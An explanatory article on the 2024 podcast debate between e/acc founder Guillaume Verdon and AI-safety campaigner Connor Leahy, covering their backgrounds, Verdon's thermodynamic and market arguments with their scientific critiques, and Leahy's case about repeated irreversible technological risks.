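# The 2024 Debate Between Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos") and Connor Leahy

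## The two speakers and how the debate came about

On 3 February 2024, the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released a three-hour debate between Guillaume Verdon and Connor Leahy on how far society should restrain technology, especially artificial intelligence. Verdon is a physicist and the founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology and AI to grow as fast as possible through markets and open competition. Leahy, then chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, holds that AI systems more capable than people could wipe out humanity. The show listed Verdon under his internet name, Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos. ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) introduced Leahy as "the world's second-most famous AI doomer", presumably after the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

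### The movement and its opponents

E/acc began online, and in May 2022 four pseudonymous authors, including Verdon, set out its ideas in a newsletter. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon recalls that pessimism about technology was spreading on social media around the turn of 2022, and that he thought such pessimism helps bring about the bad future that pessimists predict. He wanted a movement that would spread optimism the same way, which is why so much of e/acc consists of jokes and memes. The movement also has a theory, drawn from thermodynamics and a strong faith in markets, which Verdon defended at length against Leahy.

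The name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, draws on two other movements. Accelerationism, an older current of thought associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, seeks to transform society through ever faster capitalism and technical change. Effective altruism tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have come to regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers of the century. E/acc adopted the word "effective" in opposition to the altruists. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names effective altruism and AI safety as the movement's chief adversaries, and remarks that e/acc's opposition is better defined than its goals. The label covers views ranging from ordinary enthusiasm for new technology to Verdon's belief that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms if it is to spread to the stars.

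AI safety is the study of how to keep AI from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns existential risks, which are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Followers of e/acc use "doomer" as an insult for people who take these risks seriously. They also use "decel", short for decelerationist, and Fortune (2023) noted that they often aimed it at anyone who wanted to slow AI down for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running AI newsletter and is himself very worried about AI, objected in December 2023 that the word misdescribes most of the people it is aimed at. He wrote that they are keener than nearly everyone else on technology, including nuclear power, and make an exception for a few particular dangers. Leahy's history fits that description fairly well.

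### Guillaume Verdon

Verdon comes from Montreal. He studied mathematics and physics at McGill University and then took a master's degree at the University of Waterloo's Institute for Quantum Computing, where he stayed on for doctoral work. He told Fridman that he had set out to find a theory of everything and had worked on black holes and quantum cosmology before what he called a crisis of faith turned him towards building machines. At Google he contributed to TensorFlow Quantum, a software library for machine learning on quantum computers. He then moved to X, the laboratory where Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops speculative projects. Lonsdale says in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* that Verdon led its quantum deep learning work under Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders.

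Towards the end of his time at Alphabet, Verdon came to think he had been studying the wrong scales. Quantum mechanics governs the very small and cosmology the very large, but cells, bodies and economies lie in between, where, he told Fridman, the most important physics is thermodynamics, the study of heat, energy and disorder. Both e/acc and Extropic grew out of this idea. He founded Extropic, a chip company, with Trevor McCourt in 2022, after leaving his job, moving back in with his parents and spending about 100,000 on graphics processors. Its chips use bits that become 0 or 1 by chance, with probabilities the machine controls, instead of holding a fixed value as an ordinary computer's bits do. The company hopes this will make AI cheaper to run. It raised $14.1 million in its first large funding round, announced in December 2023, and Verdon was still developing its chips in 2025.

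He kept the two projects apart for as long as he could. X expected its staff to be secretive, and he carried the habit over to his company. He told Fridman that he kept the Jezos account anonymous because having to answer for every remark had narrowed what he allowed himself to think, and because he wanted people to judge his ideas without reference to his career. By late 2023 the anonymous account had about 50,000 followers, some of them powerful.

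Forbes revealed on 1 December 2023 that Verdon was Jezos. The article, Baker-White's *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (2023), opens with the account's admirers. The investor Marc Andreessen had called Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had called him "brother", and Elon Musk had praised his memes. Forbes had matched recordings of Jezos with talks that Verdon gave under his own name, and a media forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver confirmed the match. Verdon said that the reporters had also gone through company filings and his private Facebook account, and that he learned of the coming article from his investors, whom they had contacted. Forbes said the disclosure was in the public interest. Verdon thought it threatened free speech, since anyone who wanted to silence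 him would now know where to apply pressure. But he also felt cornered, so he confirmed the story and announced his company.

Verdon's opponents took his side on this point. Mowshowitz, who considers Verdon's plans for the future disastrous, opened his account by condemning Forbes and said he had seen no one defend the magazine. Verdon made good use of the attention. By the end of the month he had done the long interview with Fridman and agreed to debate.

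### Connor Leahy

Leahy, a German-American, first became known for building language models. In 2019, while OpenAI was holding back the full version of GPT-2, he was a student and put together a system in his dormitory room to train a similar model. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. Its volunteers, organised on the chat service Discord, set out to reproduce OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, and give the result away. They published a large collection of training text, The Pile, and then a series of models. One of them, GPT-J, was the largest freely available model of its kind when it came out in June 2021.

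Leahy, whom the show billed as a doomer, had done as much as almost anyone to make language models available to the public. In the debate, he and Verdon argued about open publication, among other things.

In March 2022 Leahy turned to safety and started Conjecture. Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)* lists him, Black and Gabriel Alfour as its founders and gives its aim as scaling up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Its first agenda included interpretability, the attempt to determine what a model is computing by examining its internal workings. Leahy also became a campaigner, and in March 2023 he signed the open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which ranks the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear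 war. That November he attended the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain, after warning that it would probably achieve little. By the time he met Verdon, he and the campaign group ControlAI had been arguing for some months for a government-imposed halt to the most advanced AI.

He has since made that his job. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. He now works in Washington. ControlAI's *About Us* describes a non-profit that drafts bills for the British and American legislatures and runs publicity campaigns. The group's main demand, set out in *Superintelligent AI*, is a ban on developing superintelligence.

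### How the match was made

Leahy was not the first opponent proposed. The fullest account of the earlier proposals comes from Mowshowitz, an adversary of Verdon's, who wrote in early December 2023, within days of the Forbes article. He reported that Verdon had earlier backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the Statement on AI Risk. Then Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews with scientists and AI researchers, offered a debate. Verdon had once been eager to appear on Patel's show, but he refused and accused Patel of involvement in dubious cryptocurrency schemes. Patel then suggested streaming the conversation live without a moderator, so that neither side could complain of unfair treatment or editing. Verdon turned that down as well.

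Verdon did, however, agree to debate Leahy. Both men said the debate was on. Mowshowitz, who thought Leahy a worthy opponent, cited an 83% chance that it would happen, based on the price in a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will occur. The bettors' remaining doubt seems reasonable, since the other debates had fallen through. Nobody had yet named a moderator.

It was also unclear what Verdon and Leahy would disagree about. Yudkowsky had considered debating Verdon himself but could not see what they would argue over. As he understood it, he and Verdon largely agreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes, but Verdon thought a future in which machines had replaced humanity would be good. Mowshowitz read Verdon the same way. Some of Mowshowitz's readers instead took Verdon to believe that markets would keep AI on a good course, since a dead world is bad for business,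 which would make the disagreement one about facts. Evidence could in principle change someone's mind about what AI will do, but it may have little bearing on a disagreement about what is worth wanting. Leahy spent much of the first hour trying to find out which kind of disagreement he had with Verdon.

### Format and timetable

The debate apparently had no motion or audience vote, since ML Street Talk mentions neither in its descriptions of the episode, which give the subject as technology, AI policy and human values. Mowshowitz reported in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* that the moderator stayed almost entirely out of the discussion. The two men therefore had to settle between themselves what question they were discussing, and they spent much of the three hours on that.

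The show also interviewed Leahy and his colleague Daniel Clothiaux before the debate and both debaters afterwards, at first for paying supporters only. It released much of this material on 21 April 2024 as an 80-minute episode, ML Street Talk's *Connor Leahy* (2024). The hosts added a disclaimer to the episode saying that they endorsed neither man's view and thought both "quite extreme".

The debate also has an argument map, made with the Society Library. You Are Not So Smart's *How one organization is attempting to end analysis paralysis* (2024), an interview with the library's director Jamie Joyce, explains that the staff extract claims, arguments and evidence from recordings and texts on a disputed subject, then arrange them in a database so that decision-makers can see the whole dispute without sitting through it. This method is clearly suited to a loosely moderated conversation with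 no motion.

The times in the table are for the video version, which opens with almost nine minutes of highlights and introduction. The audio version has a shorter opening, so every chapter starts 5 minutes and 9 seconds earlier. At 1:07:38, for example, the AI chapter starts in the video and the chapter on war starts in the audio.

| Starts at | Subject, after the show's chapter titles | Length in minutes |
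|---|---|---|
| 8:44 | Debate starts | 2 |
| 10:17 | Should any technology be banned? | 16 |
| 25:48 | Leaded gasoline | 8 |
| 34:06 | A method for collapsing the false vacuum | 6 |
| 40:05 | Dangerous aliens; risk tolerances (from 42:05) | 4 |
| 44:35 | Optimising for growth or for value | 13 |
| 57:47 | Is and ought | 10 |
| 1:07:38 | AI | 5 |
| 1:12:47 | War and global competition | 3 |
| 1:16:11 | Open-source designs for the F-16 fighter | 10 |
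| 1:25:46 | Offence and defence | 8 |
| 1:33:58 | Morality and value | 15 |
| 1:48:43 | What Leahy would do | 7 |
| 1:55:45 | Institutions and regulation | 36 |
| 2:31:50 | Competition or regulation | 6 |
| 2:37:59 | Existential risks and planning for the future | 9 |
| 2:46:55 | Conclusion | to the end |

In these titles, the false vacuum is a hypothetical unstable state of empty space whose collapse would destroy everything it reached. Leahy used it as a test case for dangerous knowledge. "Is and ought" refers to the distinction between what is the case and what should be. The first does not by itself establish the second.

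Verdon and Leahy are both known for their views on AI, but the first chapter named for it doesn't begin until about 59 minutes into the debate and lasts only five minutes. Institutions and regulation take up 36 minutes, by far the longest stretch. Chapter titles are a rough guide, and several of the early examples stand in for AI, but the order does reflect how the conversation went. Mowshowitz observed that Verdon's position was under examination for most of the first two hours, and the chapter on what Leahy himself would do doesn't begin until 1:48:43.

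## Verdon's case: growth, thermodynamics and open competition

Leahy spent most of two hours examining Verdon's position, which starts from thermodynamics and arrives at a policy for AI. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) is its fullest written version and appeared two months after the movement's first newsletter post. Bayeslord co-founded e/acc with Verdon and was still anonymous in December 2023. Verdon explained the same ideas at length to Fridman that month, and discussed them again with the physicist Steve Hsu in June 2026, in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*.

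The argument is based on free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Dissipating free energy means turning it into waste heat. Verdon argues that matter in a steady flow of free energy, such as sunlight on the Earth's surface, tends to form arrangements, including living things, that capture more of the flow and dissipate it faster. He told Fridman that a person gives off far more heat than a rock of the same mass, and described life as a kind of fire that goes looking for fuel. Life that copies itself dissipates more energy, so he treats evolution as a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence speeds up the search for fuel, because an organism that recognises patterns can find new sources within its own lifetime. People also form larger units, such as firms and states, and markets move resources towards the units that use them best. The notes therefore call capitalism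 a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Nick Land.

In Verdon's view, civilization continues a process that began with the first cells, and it should keep growing and using more energy. He measures its progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power they use. A Type I civilization uses as much power as reaches the Earth from the sun, a Type II uses the sun's whole output, and a Type III uses the output of a galaxy.

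The strongest form of Verdon's claim is statistical. He argues that societies that grow will make up more of the future than those that stagnate, because a stagnant society eventually meets a rival or an asteroid that it lacks the means to deal with. He concludes that anyone who wants to be part of that future should help growth along. Since nobody planned the process that produced cells, brains and markets, he sees no reason to expect a planner to run it better.

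### The theorem and the bacterium

Entropy is a physical measure of disorder, which rises overall in any irreversible process. The notes derive the tendency towards dissipation from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, an equation relating how likely a physical process is to how likely its exact reversal is, given the entropy produced:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(entropy produced / k)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts between temperature and the energy of single molecules. A process that produces entropy of 5k is e to the fifth power, or about 148, times as likely as its reversal. At 10k the ratio is about 22,000. Processes large enough to see produce so much entropy that nobody will ever see one run backwards.

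The exponential comes from the way energy affects probability, and the simplest example is a small system in contact with surroundings at temperature T. Left alone for long enough, the system occupies each arrangement with a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the arrangement's energy. Moves from any arrangement x to another arrangement y are then as frequent as moves from y to x. If x has the higher energy, the system is in x less often, so it must be more likely to move to y when it is in x than to move to x when it is in y. The ratio of these two probabilities is exp(Q/kT), where Q is the heat released in moving from x to y. Since Q/T is the entropy that the surroundings gain, this is the formula above.

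Jeremy England, then a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this reasoning to living things. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), he asked how much heat a bacterium must give off to copy itself. He sorted microscopic arrangements into two groups, those that a microbiologist would count as one live bacterium in its broth and those that would count as two. Averaging over the groups turns the equation into an inequality, in which the entropy produced must be at least k times the logarithm of P(one becomes two) / P(two become one).

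The second probability is the chance that the new cell turns back, within one division time, into the food and gases from which it grew. This is far less likely than the cell dying. England could not calculate the chance directly, but he reasoned that it must be smaller than the chance of all the cell's peptide bonds, the links that hold its proteins together, breaking on their own. An *E. coli* bacterium has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, each lasts about 600 years, and the cell divides in 20 minutes. From these figures, England estimated that the cell must give off at least about 75 kT of heat per bond. The measured figure is 220 kT, so a bacterium gives off less than three times that minimum.

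England ran the same calculation for an RNA molecule that copies itself every hour and has a half-life of four years. The copying must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction supplies roughly 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, more than the reaction supplies. Making a more durable copy must release more heat because the copy is less likely to fall apart into its ingredients. England found this intriguing in light of older arguments that RNA came before DNA in the origin of life.

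The inequality can be rearranged to give a maximum growth rate. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review, expresses this maximum as the decay rate multiplied by an exponential of the entropy produced, so more dissipation permits faster growth. In *Biology and nonequilibrium*, Ruelle (2015) rederived England's relation from different assumptions and concluded that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. Whether it does grow faster also depends on its other properties.

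*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), by England and two colleagues, makes the broader claim on which Verdon relies. When an outside source keeps shaking a collection of particles, some arrangements absorb more energy than others, much as a swing responds to pushes that come at the right moment. An arrangement that absorbs enough can jump over a barrier into a new shape. The energy then leaks away as heat, leaving the particles without what they would need to jump back. Over time, the paper argues, the collection should move through shapes that reliably absorb and dissipate energy from that source, and these shapes will look as though someone had fitted them to it. England calls this dissipative adaptation. It requires no copying or natural selection, which makes it attractive to someone who wants one principle that applies to both molecules and stock markets.

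### From theorem to tendency

Verdon told Fridman that paths which gain more free energy and dissipate more heat are exponentially more likely. The notes likewise state that the universe "exponentially" favours such futures. But the theorem compares a path only with its own reversal, so it can't be used to predict which of several different paths a system will take. For example, the ratio between the two probabilities is 148 if a process has a probability of 0.74 and its reversal 0.005, but also if the process has a probability of one in a million and its reversal one in 148 million.

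Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, wrote down what is missing. They split the rate of any jump between two states into two factors:

rate = ψ × exp(s/2)

The quantity s is the entropy produced, in units of k, and it changes sign when the jump runs backwards. The factor ψ measures how easy the passage is. It has the same value in both directions, so it cancels when the forward rate is divided by the reverse rate and doesn't appear in the theorem. But it strongly affects what happens. Suppose a system can go to state B, producing entropy of 5k through a narrow passage with ψ = 0.001, or to state C, producing only 1k through a wide one with ψ = 1. The rates are about 0.012 and 1.65, so the system goes to C some 135 times as often, although going to B produces more entropy. Similarly, paper in air would dissipate far more energy by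 burning than by lying on a desk, but it lies there for decades because it must cross a high barrier to burn.

England's broader idea has the same gap. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that a history in which a system absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a quite different history from the same starting point. England's simulation of a toy chemical system, made with Kachman and Owen, supports this. Absorbed energy drove irreversible change, but the system ended up in states that absorbed less energy than earlier ones. Past energy absorption can therefore help explain how matter reached its present state even if that state is no better at absorbing energy.

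More dissipation doesn't reliably make living machinery work better, either. Baiesi and Maes modelled kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells and runs on the fuel molecule ATP. As they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation kept rising, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. In their model of a daily biological clock, the rhythm was most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation, and a model of how senses adjust to a stimulus gave a similar result. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) offers a partial defence, describing a hierarchy in which wasteful systems come first and use up much of the free energy, so systems higher up face growing pressure to use energy efficiently. This fits the efficiency of real organisms better, but it makes "dissipate more" a poor guide for systems at the top of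 the hierarchy, where Verdon places civilization.

The sharpest reply concerns England's result on copying. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepted England's general method but rejected the usual reading of the formula. A molecule that catalyzes the making of copies must also speed up their breakdown into ingredients, because a catalyst works in both directions. Kolchinsky showed that a replicator therefore cannot both multiply and decay back into its ingredients at fixed per-capita rates. Real replicators avoid this contradiction because they decay into something else. Bacteria die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, but dead bacteria don't turn back into the nutrients they grew from. Death and division are separate processes, so the physics of one puts no useful limit on the other. With the real death rate in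 the formula, the minimum dissipation for copying a bacterium drops to 7.6 kT, less than the energy from splitting a single ATP molecule. Kolchinsky estimated that the actual dissipation is about 50 billion times larger.

The physics, then, supports something narrower than Verdon needs. Life requires a flow of free energy, and changes that dissipate a lot are hard to undo. England's calculations concern bacteria and strands of RNA, and the extension to firms, markets and galaxies is Verdon's own. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum post, places this supposed principle at the core of e/acc, so the gap is not a small one for the movement. (Even a proven tendency would leave open whether anyone ought to favour it, as Leahy was to object.)

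A more modest version of the claim does not depend on the theorem. Among things that copy themselves and compete for the same resources, those that turn resources into copies faster will become more common through ordinary natural selection. This gives Verdon a reason to expect growing societies to displace static ones under competition, but no reason to think that the winners must use the most energy or be good for the people in them.

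### Why Verdon trusts competition

The political half of Verdon's case relies much less on physics. He thinks nobody can know in advance which technologies, firms or policies will turn out well. He therefore thinks a society should try many at once and let the unsuccessful ones fail, which he calls maintaining variance.

The notes support the idea with Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which ties how fast a population's average fitness improves to the variance of fitness within it. Suppose half of all firms grow by 10% a year and half shrink by 10%, starting at equal size. Average growth is zero in the first year but 1% in the second, because the growing firms then have a larger share of the total. If the firms instead grow and shrink by 30%, average growth in the second year is 9%, so tripling the spread makes the improvement nine times as large. If a regulator forced all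 the firms to behave alike, there would be no improvement.

The example also shows that the theorem assumes successful firms stay successful, the environment doesn't change, and losing firms can shrink without causing the others to fail. Hsu raised a version of this last point with Verdon in 2026, suggesting that people worried about AI would welcome as much variance as they could get if someone kept the risk of a disaster for humans as low as possible. Verdon answered that this is impossible because disruptive inventions come from the same extremes of the distribution as disasters, so eliminating one means losing the other. He may be right about some technologies, but whether the good and bad extremes can be separated depends on the particular technology, and Fisher's theorem doesn't settle it.

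Verdon also doubts that any central authority could know enough. The notes argue that officials rely on crude models of a chaotic system and on information that degrades as it travels upwards. He gave Fridman the example of a company in which all 10,000 employees report directly to the chief executive. He thought even an AI in that job would struggle to combine so much information and act on it in time. He favoured a hierarchy in which each level handles its own decisions and the level above checks in less often.

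He uses the same chaos to dismiss estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone. In a chaotic system small uncertainties grow exponentially, he told Fridman, and people who imagine disasters don't sample the possible futures fairly, because evolution has made humans dwell on threats. He thinks the only sound starting assumption is what physics implies, which he takes to be growth. Predicting growth can be compatible with his appeal to chaos, since a forecaster can know that summer will be warmer than winter without knowing the weather on a given day. But such a general forecast gives very little comfort, because civilization as a whole could grow while any particular part of it, including humanity, disappeared. Verdon's argument from chaos therefore weakens confident reassurance about AI as much as confident alarm.

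Verdon's next reason is corruption, which he explains with an analogy from quantum computing, his former field. Quantum computers are so fragile that engineers spread each piece of information over many components, so that a fault in one component doesn't destroy it. Verdon wants to spread power in the same way, because people can be bought or go wrong. In December 2023 he gave the example of OpenAI, where a few weeks earlier a handful of board members had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and in his view nearly destroyed the company. He argues that a structure that lets a few people do this is not fault-tolerant, however good those people are.

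Verdon's main fear about AI is that very few people will control it. He told Fridman that this concentration is one of the biggest existential risks, above all if large companies ally with the state, since they could then control what everyone else knows. He considers this much likelier than a machine uprising, because many people in history have done terrible things with centralised power, whereas the uprising, he says, comes from films. He therefore wants a "separation of AI and state", freely available models that stay close behind the best private ones, and more variety in hardware, where only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and Taiwan's TSMC dominates chip production.

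Open models can keep the balance only if no developer pulls far ahead, and Verdon told Fridman that he expected steady exponential progress without a sudden leap. By June 2026, however, he was complaining to Hsu that no other company had a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos. He said the trouble then surrounding Mythos would not have arisen if OpenAI and xAI had had comparable models. By his own account, competition was not keeping the leading laboratories level at that point.

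He distrusts early regulation because of the same fear. Established companies help to write the rules, he argues, and the rules then keep newcomers out. A requirement to register hardware or models might be a small burden for a large firm but still discourage the student who would have made the next discovery, perhaps one that improved safety. He adds that demands for safety have no natural limit, because someone can always ask for more certainty and for more surveillance to achieve it.

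Verdon expects the market to make AI safe. He argues that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does, so customers will refuse to buy unreliable systems and developers will compete to make theirs reliable. When Fridman read him four proposals from a group of researchers that included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Verdon's reaction was milder than his online persona would suggest. He had already endorsed liability. He expected independent auditors to appear without a law, because buyers would want proof of reliability. He rejected as arbitrary the demand that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research money on safety.

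Fridman objected that buyers often lack information and that some sellers cheat. Verdon replied that this was why free speech mattered. Fridman also raised an argument by Hendrycks that if AI development is an evolutionary process, selection may favour AIs over humans. Verdon pointed out that humans currently do the selecting. Companies keep running the models that people find useful, just as people once bred wolves into dogs. The comparison holds as long as humans do the selecting, but it is less reassuring about a market in which AI systems do much of the buying and hold much of the power. Verdon said only that it wasn't clear to him that pure AI would win out over humans working with AI.

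### People and their successors

The most contested passage in the notes, on what comes after humanity, says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Some in the movement, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. The notes compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun circles the Earth. They add that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had prevented its successors.

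Opponents read this as a welcome to human extinction. In the comments under Mowshowitz's December 2023 essay, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one reader complained that critics spent more time on what Yudkowsky thought Verdon believed than on the manifesto, and then quoted this passage in reply. The passage doesn't completely support either side. Having no allegiance to something is different from wanting it gone, and Verdon told Fridman that the most likely future was one in which people augment themselves with AI and live alongside entirely non-biological systems, though he allowed that humans might "dilute" themselves. But human survival is not one of the goals in his thermodynamic argument, so by that argument it would not be a loss if machines replaced humanity, provided they captured more energy and spread further.

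The notes assert that "zombie" intelligences, machines that are clever but experience nothing, would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. This is meant to rule out the bleakest outcome, a universe full of such machines. The notes offer no evidence for the claim, which matters a good deal because Verdon's stated reason for spreading intelligence is that consciousness is precious.

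### What Verdon holds now

Verdon's slogan in 2026 was still "accelerate or die". In an interview with Hsu at the Manifest conference in Berkeley, where he was among many of the people he calls doomers, he defended variance, open-source models and the Kardashev scale much as before. He now applied his old charge of self-fulfilling pessimism to Anthropic, which he accused of being obsessed with building a single dominant AI for which there was no market demand. He predicted that a pause agreed between America and China would fail because both would secretly carry on.

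Verdon now talks less about producing entropy and more about persistence, the tendency of things to behave in ways that keep them in existence. He takes this idea from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes living things as predicting their surroundings and acting to avoid unpleasant surprises, and he says he is preparing papers with people from Friston's laboratory. The change helps him because few would dispute that what lasts is what remains, but it doesn't restore the link to energy. Organisms need free energy to persist, but a diamond outlasts them without using any. Verdon still needs his argument about competition to get from persistence to a civilization that captures as much energy as it can.

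He has also come to value efficiency alongside energy consumption. He said on Manifold that the ultimate good is the total amount of intelligence, which he calculates by multiplying the energy a civilization uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt. His company hopes to increase intelligence per watt ten-thousandfold. A chip that achieved this would dissipate less energy for the same amount of thinking, so his position departs from the 2022 notes, where turning more free energy into entropy faster counted as "more optimal". It is also closer to that of the physicists who found that living machinery works best at moderate rates of dissipation.

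He now speaks of symbiosis between people and machines. He wants each to align with the other's interests, and warns that a culture intent on unplugging AI could provoke the conflict it fears. He thinks AI might in turn help people redesign their genes, for longer lives or for life on Mars. He said he was at peace with every path being taken, whether by unaltered humans, hybrids or machines with no ties to humans.

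His politics have shifted less than he suggests. He told the interviewers that he used to favour pure decentralisation, but that his views "have evolved" and he now sees a need for balance. Yet he had already told Fridman in 2023 that the best arrangement lies somewhere between centralisation and decentralisation. His earlier position seemed more extreme partly because he had exaggerated it on purpose. He said in 2026 that social media rewards extremes, so he had argued against the prevailing position there to shift the range of opinion, and kept the nuances for long conversations.

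The new part of Verdon's argument is a rule for how much a government may do. He argues that control from the top of a society should be proportional to the information that reaches it, which is very little. His model is the US central bank, which sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He also wants firm rights against the state, with a First Amendment for what AI systems say and a Second Amendment for computing power, so that people can own and control their own AI as Americans may own guns. He said some regulation of AI might be acceptable one day, but he had seen no proposal of the right scope and thinks it best to have no regulation until people understand how the technology works.

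## Leahy's case: repeated risks that cannot be undone

Verdon reasons about which societies will make up most of the future, but Leahy worries that humanity, which has only one civilization to lose, will never get that far. According to a machine transcript of the debate, he told Verdon that his main concern was "the stewardship of technology" rather than AI, which was the most pressing example at the time. He said he would have cared about nuclear weapons had he been born fifty years earlier. He thought that civilization in its present state could not handle very powerful technology because he did not trust its institutions or leaders, though he allowed that better ones might manage. Mowshowitz, in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, described Leahy's position as consistent and straightforward, and extreme in relative terms.

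Leahy's position doesn't depend on a detailed forecast, and he said he didn't claim to know when something would go wrong or which invention would be responsible. He compared technological development to rolling dice repeatedly with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces. However many rolls go well, "eventually you roll death", as one listener wrote it down. He said a civilization that developed technology this way might last a hundred or even a thousand years, but would not survive in the end.

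### The arithmetic of the dice

Suppose one face of an ordinary die means ruin. A player has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving one roll but only a 16% chance of surviving ten. More generally, if the chance of ruin is p every year, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)^n

With a 1% risk each year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%, and it approaches zero over time. Cutting the risk to a constant 0.1% a year only slows this decline, so permanent survival requires a risk that keeps falling.

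| Yearly risk of ruin | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each year until it reaches 0.1% | 84% | 34% | 0.004% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each year for ever | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A constant risk of 0.1% a year and a risk that starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year give about the same chance of surviving the first century. Only the falling risk allows civilization to last, because its yearly values add up to 10% over all time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the general rule that long-run survival is possible only if the total of all future risk is finite, which roughly means that the world must eventually grow ever safer. Leahy expresses the same condition when he talks about removing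 the bad faces of the die.

According to the transcript, Leahy called failure "guaranteed" for a civilization that simply accelerates. That is an overstatement, because it follows only if some future invention is certain to be capable of destroying civilization. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that no invention can do so should put the long-run chance of survival at 50% or more. That is still a terrible gamble, so the correction only slightly weakens Leahy's argument.

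### One path through time

Leahy also told Verdon that the world is non-ergodic, because "you can die". In an ergodic process, following one path for long enough gives the same average as looking at many paths at once. For example, a gas molecule in a bottle eventually spends as much time in each part of the bottle as any other molecule does. In a non-ergodic process the two averages differ, so an average over many possible paths can mislead someone who lives through only one.

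The physicist Ole Peters illustrates this with a gamble, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability, so the average gain is 5% a round. After two rounds, 100 dollars becomes 225, 90, 90 or 36, all equally likely. The average is 110.25, but three of the four results are losses. Since a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9, a typical player loses about 5% a round and has half a cent left of each dollar after 100 rounds. The average over all possible players rises more than 130-fold in that time, because a tiny number are extremely lucky. As Peters argued in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), how someone might fare in a parallel universe is irrelevant to the person deciding whether to play.

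Extinction wipes out all of a civilization's earlier gains. Suppose that each century a civilization has a 90% chance of doubling its wealth and a 10% chance of perishing. Its expected wealth grows by 80% a century and reaches about 127,000 times its starting level after twenty centuries, but its chance of surviving that long is only 12%.

Verdon claims that growing societies will make up more of the future. That would be true if a thousand separate societies took that gamble, since about 120 would survive and become immensely rich. But all of humanity is taking it together, so an accident that kills everyone would leave no other society to carry on. Leahy thinks technology is becoming powerful enough to cause such an accident. Settling other planets might separate the risks again, which gives a believer in growth a reason to hurry, but it would help only against dangers that can't reach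 those planets.

### The black ball

Commentators sympathetic to Leahy noted that the dice resemble an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent a technology. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

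Bostrom's example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, and that would have spread the secret. Even if the United States had closed its physics departments, scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. Governments might have confiscated glass and batteries after the first cities were destroyed, but glass fragments would have remained everywhere. Bostrom concludes that people were lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

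Bostrom uses "by default" to mean a world in which states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. A civilization that changed these conditions might survive a black ball, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that humanity is doomed. He also sets the threshold for devastation below extinction, at the death of at least 15% of the world's people or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A civilization could recover from that and go on taking risks, so Leahy's argument needs a stricter version, in which the loss is permanent.

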